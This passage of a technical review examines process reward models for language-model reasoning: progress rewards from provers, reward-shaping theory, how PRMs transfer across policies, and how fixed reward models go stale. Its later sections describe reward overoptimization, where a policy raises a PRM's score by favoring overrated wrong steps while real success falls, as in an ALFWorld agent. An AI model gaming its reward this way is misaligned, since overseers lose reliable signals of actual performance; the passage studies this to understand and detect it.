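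Setlur and colleagues also tried to make the strong 9B prover useful to the 2B policy by reducing the prover's reward for each further step it needed to reach the answer. A good step should then earn more because it leaves fewer steps to complete. The 2B prover without this adjustment still did better. They explain that a strong prover tends to write its own solution from the beginning instead of building on the policy's steps, so it needs about the same number of steps from any prefix.

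### A prover that falls behind the policy

Setlur and colleagues report that both provers became weaker than the policy within a few updates, yet the fixed PAVs kept helping. The 9B prover can't have become weaker than the 2B policy, because that policy ended at about 26%, while the 9B model already solved around 40% of the problems before reinforcement learning. But the 2B prover did fall behind, and it was the better prover in both runs. In the 9B run, it was weaker than the policy from the start.

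This is good evidence that a step reward can remain useful after the policy has become stronger than the model that defines the reward. The prover only has to distinguish the policy's good steps from its bad ones, and a weak model can sometimes do that better than a strong one. The runs lasted 10,000 updates for the 2B policy and 5,000 for the 9B policy, so they can't rule out a later decline.

Setlur and colleagues couldn't test a prover that changes during training, although they believe updating it would increase the gains. The table above gives a reason to doubt this for best-of-K provers. Suppose training raises the policy's chances of success from the two harder steps from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.7. The chances for a best-of-4 prover rebuilt from the improved policy would differ by less than 0.01, while those for the original prover would still differ by 0.25. Updating the prover would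 then also require a smaller K. Setlur and colleagues list how to design good provers for a changing policy as an open problem, and suggest training the prover and the policy together as a two-player game.

### When an old prover's values cancel out

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a more general result. If each step's reward is its exact progress under some prover, the policy that maximizes the total reward over the whole solution is also the best policy for the original reward. This holds for any prover, however weak or outdated.

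The proof is short for a language model's solutions, where each step leads to exactly one new prefix and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Progress is then simply the change in the prover's value. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $R$ the final reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The progress from step $t$ to the end adds up to

$$\sum_{h=t}^{H} A^\mu(s_h,a_h) = \sum_{h=t}^{H}\big(V^\mu(s_{h+1}) - V^\mu(s_h)\big) = R - V^\mu(s_t).$$

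Every intermediate value appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last values remain. The last is the value of the complete solution, which is $R$. In the baker's solution, the four progress values of +0.25, 0, −0.75 and −0.125 add up to −0.625, which is the final reward of 0 minus the 5/8 chance of success from the problem alone.

The remaining prover term, $V^\mu(s_t)$, is the same for every step the policy might take next, so it drops out of the average update just as $b(s)$ did. Such a term is called a baseline in reinforcement learning. A good baseline makes updates less noisy, and an old prover's value may do this poorly. If the algorithm rewards each step with all the progress that follows, a stale prover therefore affects the speed of learning but not its goal, and a well-chosen prover can't improve the average direction of the updates.

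Rewarding steps with Q-values instead of progress has no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step problem, in which the rewards can be read as chances of success. The policy chooses approach B or C, then takes either a better or a worse second step. With the better second step, B always succeeds and C succeeds two times in three. With the worse one, B always fails and C succeeds half the time. The prover chooses B and always takes the worse second step. The table shows the rewards when the policy takes the better second step.

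| First step | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Approach C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Adding up Q-values counts approach C's chance of success twice, once for choosing C and again for finishing it. A policy that maximizes this sum chooses C and loses a third of the achievable reward. Progress sums to the true reward here because the prover's chance of success at the start is zero.

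The cancellation comes from an older theory of reward shaping, the use of extra rewards to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that a developer can score every state and add the change in score to each move's reward without changing which policies are best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds even if the scores are wrong or change during training, as long as every finished state scores zero. The true reward then has to come from elsewhere, such as a program that checks the answer.

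### Why immediate progress gives a different update

Setlur and colleagues reward each step with the policy's own chance of success plus $\alpha$ times that step's progress, without adding the progress of later steps. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reimplements the method with a best-of-4 prover. Its update formula gives every word in a step the solution's outcome reward and that step's progress, and also leaves out the progress of later steps.

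The intermediate values therefore don't cancel. The reward for a step includes the prover's value after it, $V^\mu(s_{h+1})$, which varies with the step taken, and no later reward subtracts it. So the prover can change the direction of learning for better or worse, depending on how good the prover is.

In the two-step problem, the first step earns progress of 0 for approach B and 1/2 for approach C, because the prover can't finish B. If the policy has already learned the better second steps, its effective reward is 1 for B and $2/3 + \alpha/2$ for C, so the update favors C whenever $\alpha$ is greater than 2/3. The Gemma runs used $\alpha$ values of 3 and 5. This prover violates the condition that prover and policy shouldn't rank steps too differently, which leads to a worse policy even though every progress value is exact.

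The two results are compatible because any prover is safe when its values cancel over the complete solution, as in Jia and colleagues' result, but Setlur and colleagues stop the values from canceling, so their choice of prover matters. A paper that cites Jia and colleagues to justify a reward like Setlur and colleagues' claims too much. *TACO* (2026), which rewards a tool-using agent for the change in its chance of a correct answer, is more careful. It says that the shaping theorem supports the form of its reward but doesn't guarantee the result of training, partly because its method compares rewards across a group of solutions and only approximates the values.

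### When the values come from a trained model

The theorem of Setlur and colleagues assumes exact progress, but in practice a PAV predicts it, and they list the resulting errors as a limitation. Suppose the PAV overrates one prefix by 0.3. The step that leads to this prefix receives 0.3 too much reward, and whichever step comes next receives 0.3 too little. If the algorithm adds up all later progress, the two errors cancel. If it uses only immediate progress, the first step keeps the extra 0.3. The shortfall is the same for every possible next step, so it doesn't affect the policy's choice among them.

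Even with a full sum, the errors cancel only if the final reward comes from the answer checker. If the PAV also scores the finished solution, the sum is its final score minus its first. The policy then learns to raise the PAV's final score, even where that score is wrong.

Jia and colleagues do allow for an estimated reward, which may have any form. Let $\varepsilon$ be its mean squared error on the data used to fit it. If the policy maximizes the estimated reward perfectly, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

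$$2H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,\varepsilon}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest ratio of how often any policy could reach a given prefix and step to how often they occur in the data. If a policy can reach a prefix that the data never contain, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also loose on prefixes that the data cover well. With ten steps and a typical error of 0.1, it allows accuracy to fall by 2 even if the coefficient is 1, although accuracy can't fall by more than 1.

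Coverage is especially hard to achieve for language models because the prefix contains everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a prefix again. Discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of single steps then becomes coverage of complete solutions. If a trained policy is twice as likely as the generator to take each step of a ten-step solution, it is 1,024 times as likely to write the whole solution. A PAV with a small average error on the generator's solutions can therefore still be wrong on the prefixes that the policy comes to prefer, and neither theorem protects against this.

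The Gemma experiments suggest that a PAV can tolerate some of this shift. Setlur and colleagues trained each PAV on solutions from its prover, so the PAV that worked best for the 9B policy had learned from solutions written by the 2B model. Both models came from the same family and had trained on the same dataset, so their solutions were probably more alike than those of two unrelated models.

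## How well do process reward models judge solutions from other models?

Developers often use a PRM with a policy that didn't help produce its training data, because labeling new solutions for every policy takes a lot of compute. The policy's prefixes may then differ from those the PRM was trained on, and the policy may be more or less likely than the completer to reach a correct answer from them.

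### One policy, two sources of training data

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRM-BAS*, measured how much this mismatch hurts performance by keeping the policy fixed and swapping the PRM's training data. Their models answer questions about images. The researchers treated every 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a solution as a step. At each point a model proposed several next steps, gave each a soft label based on its own completions, and continued from the one with the highest label.

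Qwen2-VL-7B and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B each produced data in this way. Hu and colleagues trained one PRM on each model's data and a third on the combined data. Each PRM then guided Qwen2-VL-7B in a beam search whose beam narrows as the solution gets longer. The table shows accuracy in percent on four benchmarks.

| Source of the PRM's data | MathVista | MathVision | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
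| No PRM, policy alone | 58.2 | 16.3 | 83.0 | 57.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, the policy itself | 67.2 | 22.8 | 86.0 | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 | 23.4 | 85.4 | 70.4 | 61.1 |
| Both | 67.2 | 23.4 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 62.4 |

The PRM trained on the policy's own data did better by 1.2 points on average, and adding the other model's data barely changed the result. Hu and colleagues conclude that data from the policy itself is central to training an effective PRM. That seems too strong, since the PRM trained on the other model's data still improved results by 7.3 points, compared with 8.5, and did slightly better on MathVision. But the two models are closely related, so the gap could be larger for a less similar pair.

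The experiment can't separate the generator's effect from the completer's, because each model completed only the solutions it had started. Separating them would require Qwen2.5-VL-7B to complete solutions that Qwen2-VL-7B started, and the reverse. The Qwen2-VL-7B data might also be better for training PRMs, whichever policy they guide. Repeating the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy would help test this. The PRMs were also trained starting from Qwen2-VL-7B, so they may have learned more easily from that model's text.

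### Policies that contributed no data

Hu and colleagues also used the full PRM to guide four models that had not contributed to its training data, and all four improved. The next table lists them with the two models that did contribute, ordered by accuracy without a PRM. The figures are averages over the same four benchmarks.

| Policy | Relation to the training data | Alone | With the PRM | Gain |
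|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | Different family | 43.4 | 50.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Same family | 43.5 | 54.8 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Contributed data | 53.8 | 62.4 | 8.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | Different family | 53.9 | 56.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Same family | 54.1 | 60.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Contributed data | 62.0 | 66.4 | 4.4 |

A model that contributed no data gained the most, so gains alone are a poor measure of how well a PRM transfers. Comparing models that start from about the same accuracy is more informative. Among the three models near 54%, the one that contributed data gained 8.6 points, another model from its family gained 6.6, and the InternVL model gained 3.0. The two models near 43% show a similar gap between the families. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to InternVL's writing style, which was absent from the PRM's training data.

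They consider this dependence a minor problem in practice, because developers usually want to improve one particular model and can label that model's solutions. This view is reasonable as long as the model doesn't change.

### Why a strong policy may gain less

Two policies with the same accuracy can still differ in how much a PRM could possibly help them. Suppose a PRM has to choose between two solutions to the same problem, and picks the right one with probability $a$ whenever exactly one is right. If the policy solves the problem with probability $p$, both solutions are right with probability $p^2$ and exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$. The gain over a single solution is therefore

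$$p^2 + 2a\,p(1-p) - p = (2a-1)\,p(1-p).$$

With $a = 0.8$, a policy that solves the problem half the time gains 15 points, but one that solves it 90% of the time gains only 5.4. The PRM judges both policies equally well, so the smaller gain is not evidence that it transfers poorly.

Choosing among a policy's solutions can raise accuracy only on problems that the policy solves some of the time. If a policy always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest, its accuracy stays at 50% whichever solutions are chosen. The InternVL models may have gained less for this reason. One way to check is to compare pass@1, the accuracy of a single solution, with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions is correct.

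A lack of room for improvement can't explain a drop in accuracy. Under the formula, a PRM that guesses at random has $a = 0.5$ and a gain of zero, and accuracy falls only if the PRM prefers wrong solutions to right ones.

This makes some early evidence on transfer hard to interpret. Hanning Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested PRMs on stronger policies than the ones that produced their data. They made one dataset with a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned for mathematics and another with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. In each case the same model wrote 15 solutions per problem and completed every step 16 times. For a step with success rate $q$, the label is

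$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\!\big(1-q+q\,e^{\eta}\big),$$

which approaches the soft label when $\eta$ is small and the hard label when it is large. A step with two successes out of 16 has a soft label of 0.125. It gets 0.29 with $\eta = 2$, the setting for the Mistral data, and 0.79 with $\eta = 10$, the setting for the DeepSeek data.

The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when these PRMs choose among the policy's solutions.

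| Source of the PRM's data | Policy | Single solution | Best of 4 | Best of 64 | Gain with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | The same Mistral model | 29.4 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0 | 52.6 | 57.0 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek | The same DeepSeek model | 42.8 | 50.8 | 53.5 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 4.2 |

The gains are roughly half as large for the new policies. Hanning Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Mistral PRM gives low scores to steps the weak Mistral model couldn't finish, even when the stronger policy could. That may be right, but the new policies also differ in how much room they have for improvement. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL has an accuracy near 50%, which would leave plenty of room if it solved most problems about half the time, but much less if reinforcement learning had made its solutions to each problem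 more alike. Measuring the loss from transfer would require having a PRM trained on that policy's own solutions choose among the same candidates.

The results for larger N are somewhat easier to interpret, because adding candidates can't reduce the number of problems that have at least one correct candidate. On solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a PRM trained on plain soft labels reached 69.3% with 16 candidates and fell to 68.3% with 64, so it must have ranked some of the new wrong solutions above correct ones. But this PRM hardly improved after eight candidates even on solutions from the model that produced its data, so the change of policy is only part of the explanation.

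The ORM transferred worse than the PRMs. When the ORM trained on Mistral data chose among solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, its accuracy fell from 55.2% with 16 candidates to 53.4% with 64. On the easier GSM8K problems, its accuracy with 64 candidates was 88.1%, no better than taking a single solution.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, show that gains from search shrink as policies get stronger. With the best search strategy they found for each policy, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 44.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, from 31.6% to 76.4%, but by only 8 points for the largest, from 83.8% to 91.8%. Search removed 65% of the smallest model's errors and 49% of the largest model's, so most of the difference in point gains comes from the largest model having fewer errors to correct.

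### Search makes a poor match more costly

Liu and colleagues combined seven PRMs with policies of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared best-of-N, beam search and a variant that runs several separate beam searches to keep the solutions diverse. They found that a poor match between PRM and policy can matter more in a search than in best-of-N.

Each PRM guided searches by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. With the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, accuracy rose substantially as the searches got larger. With the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, accuracy stayed low and was worse than with majority voting. The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, except that the smaller Skywork PRM also did poorly.

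Distribution shift, to which Liu and colleagues attribute the failures, can't be the whole explanation, because none of the seven PRMs had been trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The successful ones were trained on solutions from a fine-tuned Llama-2 and several Qwen mathematics models, and the unsuccessful ones on solutions from Mistral and DeepSeek models. The two RLHFlow PRMs failed even though they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model as the policy. Liu and colleagues also found that search accuracy rose with a PRM's general ability to find errors, so a good PRM may do better on an unfamiliar policy than a poor PRM would on a familiar one.

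Best-of-N usually worked better than search with the *Math-Shepherd* and RLHFlow PRMs, and search worked better with the others. Best-of-N uses the PRM only once, at the end, whereas a few bad scores early in a search can eliminate every sound prefix. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (2026) describes a related failure, in which larger searches reach unfamiliar prefixes that the PRM scores too highly. The same PRM can therefore seem to transfer well in one test and badly in another.

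Small policies did better with search and large ones with best-of-N, which was the best method for 72B policies at every difficulty level. Liu and colleagues explain that strong models don't need help with each step. They also report that a 7B PRM achieved good results with a 72B policy, so a PRM doesn't have to be as large as the model it judges.

The two RLHFlow PRMs share a base model but were trained on solutions from different generators. The DeepSeek solutions averaged 333 tokens and the Mistral solutions 237, and the DeepSeek steps were also longer. With the same policy and search budget, searches guided by the DeepSeek-trained PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as those guided by the Mistral-trained PRM. In one example, the Mistral-trained PRM gave high scores to short solutions with wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that each PRM learned to prefer solutions of the length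 it was trained on, which would push any policy toward the generator's style. But the labels in the two datasets also came from different completers, so comparing these two PRMs can't confirm this explanation.

### Models that reason at length

Style differences are much greater for reasoning models, which check and correct their own work as they write. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PRM made for ordinary solutions can guide such models. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, one of the successful PRMs in the experiments above. At each step, the policy wrote five continuations, each ending at a blank line, and the PRM chose one to keep.

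The table compares four standard mathematics models with three reasoning models. Each cell gives percent accuracy, first without the PRM and then with it.

| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
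| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

All twelve results for the standard models improved, while eight of the nine for the reasoning models got worse. Many of the losses are small. With 500 problems and an accuracy of 72%, the standard error is about two points, so the drops for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500 are weak evidence on their own. However, eight losses out of nine are harder to attribute to chance.

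Limited room for improvement explains some of the missing gains. Qwen3-8B scored 74% on MATH-500 with one attempt and 75% with the best of four, so the PRM could add almost nothing. Limited room can't explain the losses, since choosing continuations at random would leave accuracy roughly unchanged.

The exception is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's gain of 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, the largest change in the table. It contradicts the conclusion of Dontsov and colleagues that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models. The model's accuracy with the PRM was higher than its pass@4 of 32%, the only result in the table where this happened.

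The reasoning models' scores without the PRM are also suspiciously low. On MATH-500, this model got 54%, whereas Liu and colleagues list 92.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of similar size trained on the same kind of reasoning. Something in the setup, such as a length limit, may have lowered the scores. If it was a length limit, the PRM could have changed accuracy by making solutions shorter or longer, regardless of how well it judged the mathematics.

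### Is formatting the cause?

Dontsov and colleagues argue that the PRM judges reasoning models' solutions by how the text looks. They support this with two analyses of the PRM's internal activity. In the first, they used simple linear models, called probes, to predict the PRM's score for a step from the activity in a single layer. For standard models' solutions, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and prediction improved only in the later layers. For reasoning models' solutions, probes from the second layer onward explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers mostly carry simple information about the text, so the PRM may be scoring these solutions on superficial features.

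The second analysis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break a network's activity down into features that each tend to respond to a recognizable pattern. Of the 32,768 features in a middle layer, 50 were much more active on text from reasoning models. Ten of these responded to mathematical content, and the other 40, or 80%, responded to spacing, punctuation, special characters and similar details.

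The 80% figure covers only the 50 features that Dontsov and colleagues selected for being more active on reasoning text. Such text is formatted differently, so features that detect formatting were likely to be among them, and the figure can't be generalized to everything the PRM detects. It also doesn't measure how much any feature affects the score, since a PRM could detect unusual spacing without scoring the solution differently.

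The probes have a similar weakness, since they predict the PRM's score and not whether that score is right. Scores could be easy to predict from early layers for many reasons, for instance if they depended mostly on how far the solution had progressed. Both analyses therefore show that reasoning text correlates with a different pattern of activity in the PRM, but not that this pattern causes the wrong choices, although Dontsov and colleagues present it as the mechanism.

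A more direct test would be to switch off the 40 features and check whether the PRM then chooses better steps. Another would be to rewrite the reasoning in the style of a standard solution and score it again. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that rewording a correct solution barely changes the score a PRM gives it, which is some evidence that PRMs are not generally sensitive to style.

Another possible cause is that reasoning models often pursue a wrong idea and then abandon it. A PRM that looks for errors may reject the prefix even if the model was about to correct itself. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM could be prone to this, because its developers used a judge to remove flawed steps that completions had labeled as good. Splitting text at blank lines also produces many fragments that are neither right nor wrong, such as a decision to check the last result. The PRM did help DeepSeekMath-7B, which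 was trained with reinforcement learning but not to think at length. Dontsov and colleagues reasonably infer that the long thinking matters more than the reinforcement learning, though they have only one such model.

A PRM can still help choose among a reasoning model's finished solutions. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a PRM trained on mathematics to choose among programs written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. The chosen programs beat both a single attempt and majority voting on three of four programming benchmarks. Their lead over a single attempt was 4.8 to 5.8 points on those three, and they scored 0.1 points below it on the fourth. This PRM started from a 72B model, ten times the size of the one that Dontsov and colleagues used, and it chose among complete solutions instead of single steps. Either difference could explain the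 better result.

### New problems and new subjects

Tests of transfer often change the problems as well as the policy, so they can blame the policy for errors that harder questions caused. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two with a simple identity. Let $r(s)$ be the PRM's score for a prefix $s$, $V^\mu(s)$ the completer's chance of success from there and $V^\pi(s)$ the policy's. Then

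$$r(s) - V^\pi(s) = \big[r(s) - V^\mu(s)\big] + \big[V^\mu(s) - V^\pi(s)\big].$$

The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting its own completer. The second is the difference between the completer and the policy, which would remain even if the PRM had learned its labels perfectly.

Qiao and colleagues measured both for a PRM that scores solutions to questions about images. They first kept the source of the labels the same and varied only the problems. On held-out problems from a familiar dataset, the errors varied but centered on zero. The errors were much larger on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems left out of training. A PRM can therefore be unreliable on new problems even when the policy stays the same.

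A weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, then finished the solutions. On familiar problems from the UniGeo dataset, the PRM now overestimated their chance of success. This is good evidence that the completer has a separate effect, because the prefixes came from the existing data and only the model finishing them changed. The bias was greater on MathVision, but that result combines the effects of the weaker completer, new problems, and prefixes written by the weak model. An unfamiliar writing style would also show up in the first bracket, just as an unfamiliar problem would.

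*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found the same overestimation in several PRMs, with larger errors for weaker policies and harder problems. Overestimation doesn't necessarily lead to bad choices. If the policy's chance of success were always half the completer's, every score would be too high, but the ranking of steps would stay the same.

Two sound steps can rank differently for the completer and the policy if they need different skills. Suppose the completer has a 90% chance of success with an elegant approach and 80% with a laborious one, while the policy has 10% and 40%. A PRM that has learned the completer's chances will choose the elegant approach, even though the policy is more likely to succeed with the laborious one. We can't tell how often this happens from the PRM's average overestimation.

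A PRM can transfer well to a new subject. Chen and colleagues trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, and used both to choose among programs. Across three policies and four benchmarks, the mathematics PRM did better than the programming PRM in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. Both PRMs judged programs from the same policies, so the comparison can't show how well either would transfer to a different policy.

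### Training a policy from another family

All the tests so far used a PRM to select steps or solutions from a policy that didn't change. *HumblePRM* (2026) describes a cross-family test during training, which aimed to teach models to hold back when an image is ambiguous. Reward models built on Qwen 3.5 0.8B supervised the training of Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model with different training data and a different way of processing images. The table gives the results in percent.

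| Gemma 4 E4B | Clear images | Ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1 | 59.0 |
| After training with the ORM | 62.6 | 55.4 |
| After training with the PRM | 63.2 | 63.6 |

On ambiguous images, training with the PRM improved the policy, while training with the ORM made it worse. The same happened when the policy was a Qwen model. A PRM can therefore provide a useful training reward for a model from another family. The comparison doesn't include a PRM trained on Gemma's own solutions, so we don't know how much the mismatch reduced the benefit.

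## What happens when the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains?

In most of the tests so far, the policy didn't change. During reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, but a fixed PRM gives a particular prefix the same score throughout training.

When the reward model stays fixed, its accuracy can fall only if the policy starts writing different prefixes or the right score for an old prefix changes. That score can change only if it stands for the current policy's chance of success, not if it measures the prefix's correctness.

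### How accuracy can fall

Suppose a PRM judges 90% of familiar prefixes correctly but only 55% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the policy's prefixes are unfamiliar at the start of training, the PRM's average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.55 \approx 0.88.$$

If training raises the unfamiliar share to 60%, the average becomes

$$0.40 \times 0.90 + 0.60 \times 0.55 = 0.69.$$

The PRM still judges each kind of prefix as well as before. A developer who repeats the original test will measure 88% again, because that test contains the old mix of prefixes. Only a test on the policy's current solutions would reveal the drop.

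This example leaves out the PRM's effect on the change in prefixes. In training, the PRM's scores influence which steps become more common, so the new prefixes are not a random sample of unfamiliar text.

### Why optimization does worse than random drift

Suppose a policy can take weak, good or overrated steps. Weak steps lead to the right answer 30% of the time, good steps 70% and overrated steps 10%. The PRM scores weak and good steps accurately but gives overrated steps a score of 0.95. At first the policy takes weak steps 60% of the time, good steps 39.9% and overrated steps 0.1%.

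An idealized update multiplies each step's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $r$ is the PRM's score for that step and $\eta$ is the total amount of training. The table shows the result.

| Amount of training (η) | Share of overrated steps | Average PRM score | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.46 | 46% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.63 | 63% |
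| 10 | 2.9% | 0.70 | 67% |
| 20 | 27% | 0.77 | 54% |
| 30 | 82% | 0.90 | 21% |

Training helps at first, because good steps replace weak ones. Once few weak steps are left, the policy can raise its score only by taking more steps that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while success falls. Random drift would be very unlikely to increase these overrated steps from 0.1% to 82%, though it could cause a smaller increase.

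The PRM made the same errors throughout. Its scores would have been accurate 99.9% of the time in a test on the original policy's steps, so high accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well the PRM will work as a reward.

Scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give too much credit to steps that are plausible but wrong. It also proves that in best-of-N selection, accepting some wrong solutions limits the accuracy that any number of samples can reach. If a PRM rejects many correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, the developer only has to sample more. Low scores do more harm in training than in best-of-N selection, because the policy gradually stops taking the steps that the PRM underrates.

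### The same reward model, frozen and updated

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of a fixed and a changing reward model. Its method, PRIME, keeps updating the PRM during training using only the correctness of final answers. To test whether the updates matter, the researchers used the same pretrained PRM in two training runs. They froze it in one and kept training it on the policy's current solutions in the other.

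The policy was a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model fine-tuned on 230,000 examples. The PRM started from the same fine-tuned model and was trained on another 500,000 examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. It was an implicit PRM, which scores each token by a log-probability ratio between two language models. In both runs, the policy was also rewarded for correct final answers.

During training, Cui and colleagues paired correct solutions with wrong ones and counted how often each PRM gave the correct one the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. The frozen PRM's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the updated PRM's accuracy rose. The policy trained with the updated PRM also solved more of its training problems.

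Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to distribution shift and describe it as overoptimization, but the accuracy curve is consistent with either. The policy could have drifted to solutions that the PRM had never learned to judge, or it could have learned to write wrong solutions that the PRM overrates. The pairs may also have become harder to rank, since a policy's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler as it improves. Harder pairs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the updated PRM improved on solutions from a policy that was also improving.

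The updated PRM also had more training data by the end, which could have helped even if the new solutions had come from the original policy. Another run makes this explanation less likely. Cui and colleagues started a PRM as a copy of the fine-tuned model, without the 500,000 extra examples. At first it gave every token a reward of zero, so everything it learned came from the policy's current solutions. The policy did better in this run than in the other two. Data from the current policy therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of data.

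A PRM that is one update behind is evidently recent enough to train the policy. By default, PRIME scores each batch of solutions before the PRM has learned from them. When Cui and colleagues updated the PRM first and then scored the batch again, its accuracy rose, but the policy's training results were about the same. A more accurate PRM therefore doesn't always produce a better policy.

These results are only indirect evidence about PRMs trained on labels derived from rollouts, because the PRM in PRIME learned from the correctness of complete solutions and its accuracy was also measured by comparing complete solutions. A PRM could become worse at ranking complete solutions while remaining good at comparing possible next steps, or the reverse.

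A fixed step reward can remain useful, despite the frozen PRM's decline. The fixed progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, described earlier, kept helping over thousands of updates, even after the policy had surpassed the prover, though their policies also received the outcome reward.

### An agent that raised its score and failed more tasks

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because its PRM did learn from rollouts. The policy plays ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It has up to 30 turns per task. In each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, which together count as one step, and then reads the result.

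Choudhury labeled the steps by having the policy play each task many times. A step's label is the average result of all the episodes in which the policy took that step in that situation, with later rewards discounted. The policy is therefore both generator and completer, so at the start of training the labels describe exactly the model that the PRM will reward.

Choudhury trained a PRM on 10,000 such rollouts and then used it to train the policy. The PRM's score on validation data rose throughout. The success rate climbed to 82%, but began to fall after 400 training steps and eventually reached 70%. In the invented table above, the score also keeps rising after success has peaked.

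Choudhury proposes two causes for the falling success rate. The policy may have moved too far from the rollouts that the PRM learned from, or there may have been too few rollouts for the PRM to generalize well. To investigate the second cause, Choudhury trained PRMs on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts. The training objective is meant to control for the first by penalizing the policy for moving away from the version that produced the PRM's data. But the penalty only slows this drift, so the decline could still reflect both causes.

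Choudhury tried to detect this problem with an ensemble of PRMs, each trained on a different part of the data, but the method failed. If the policy were exploiting an error in one PRM, that PRM's scores should have diverged from the others'. Instead, all the scores rose during training.

An ensemble can reveal only the errors that its members don't share. PRMs trained on the same policy's episodes will probably have the same situations missing from their training data and may overrate the same actions. Choudhury leaves open how to detect overoptimization without measuring success directly, which is difficult at scale because the agent has to play through whole tasks.

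Another of Choudhury's results suggests that the PRM doesn't go stale quickly. In best-of-N selection, the policy proposed 16 responses at each turn and the PRM chose one. The table shows the success rate on 134 unfamiliar tasks for a PRM trained on the original policy's rollouts.

| Policy | Alone | With the original PRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 64.9% | 67.9% | 3.0 points |
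| After 400 steps of training with this PRM | 73.9% | 84.3% | 10.4 points |

The PRM helped the later policy more than the policy whose rollouts it had learned from. The gains were only 14 and 4 extra tasks, respectively, so the difference is uncertain, and the later policy may have gained more because it proposed good actions more often. Still, the PRM remained useful for choosing actions after 400 steps of training against it. A policy can apparently gain from a fixed PRM for some time before further training does harm.

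### Failures that need no long drift

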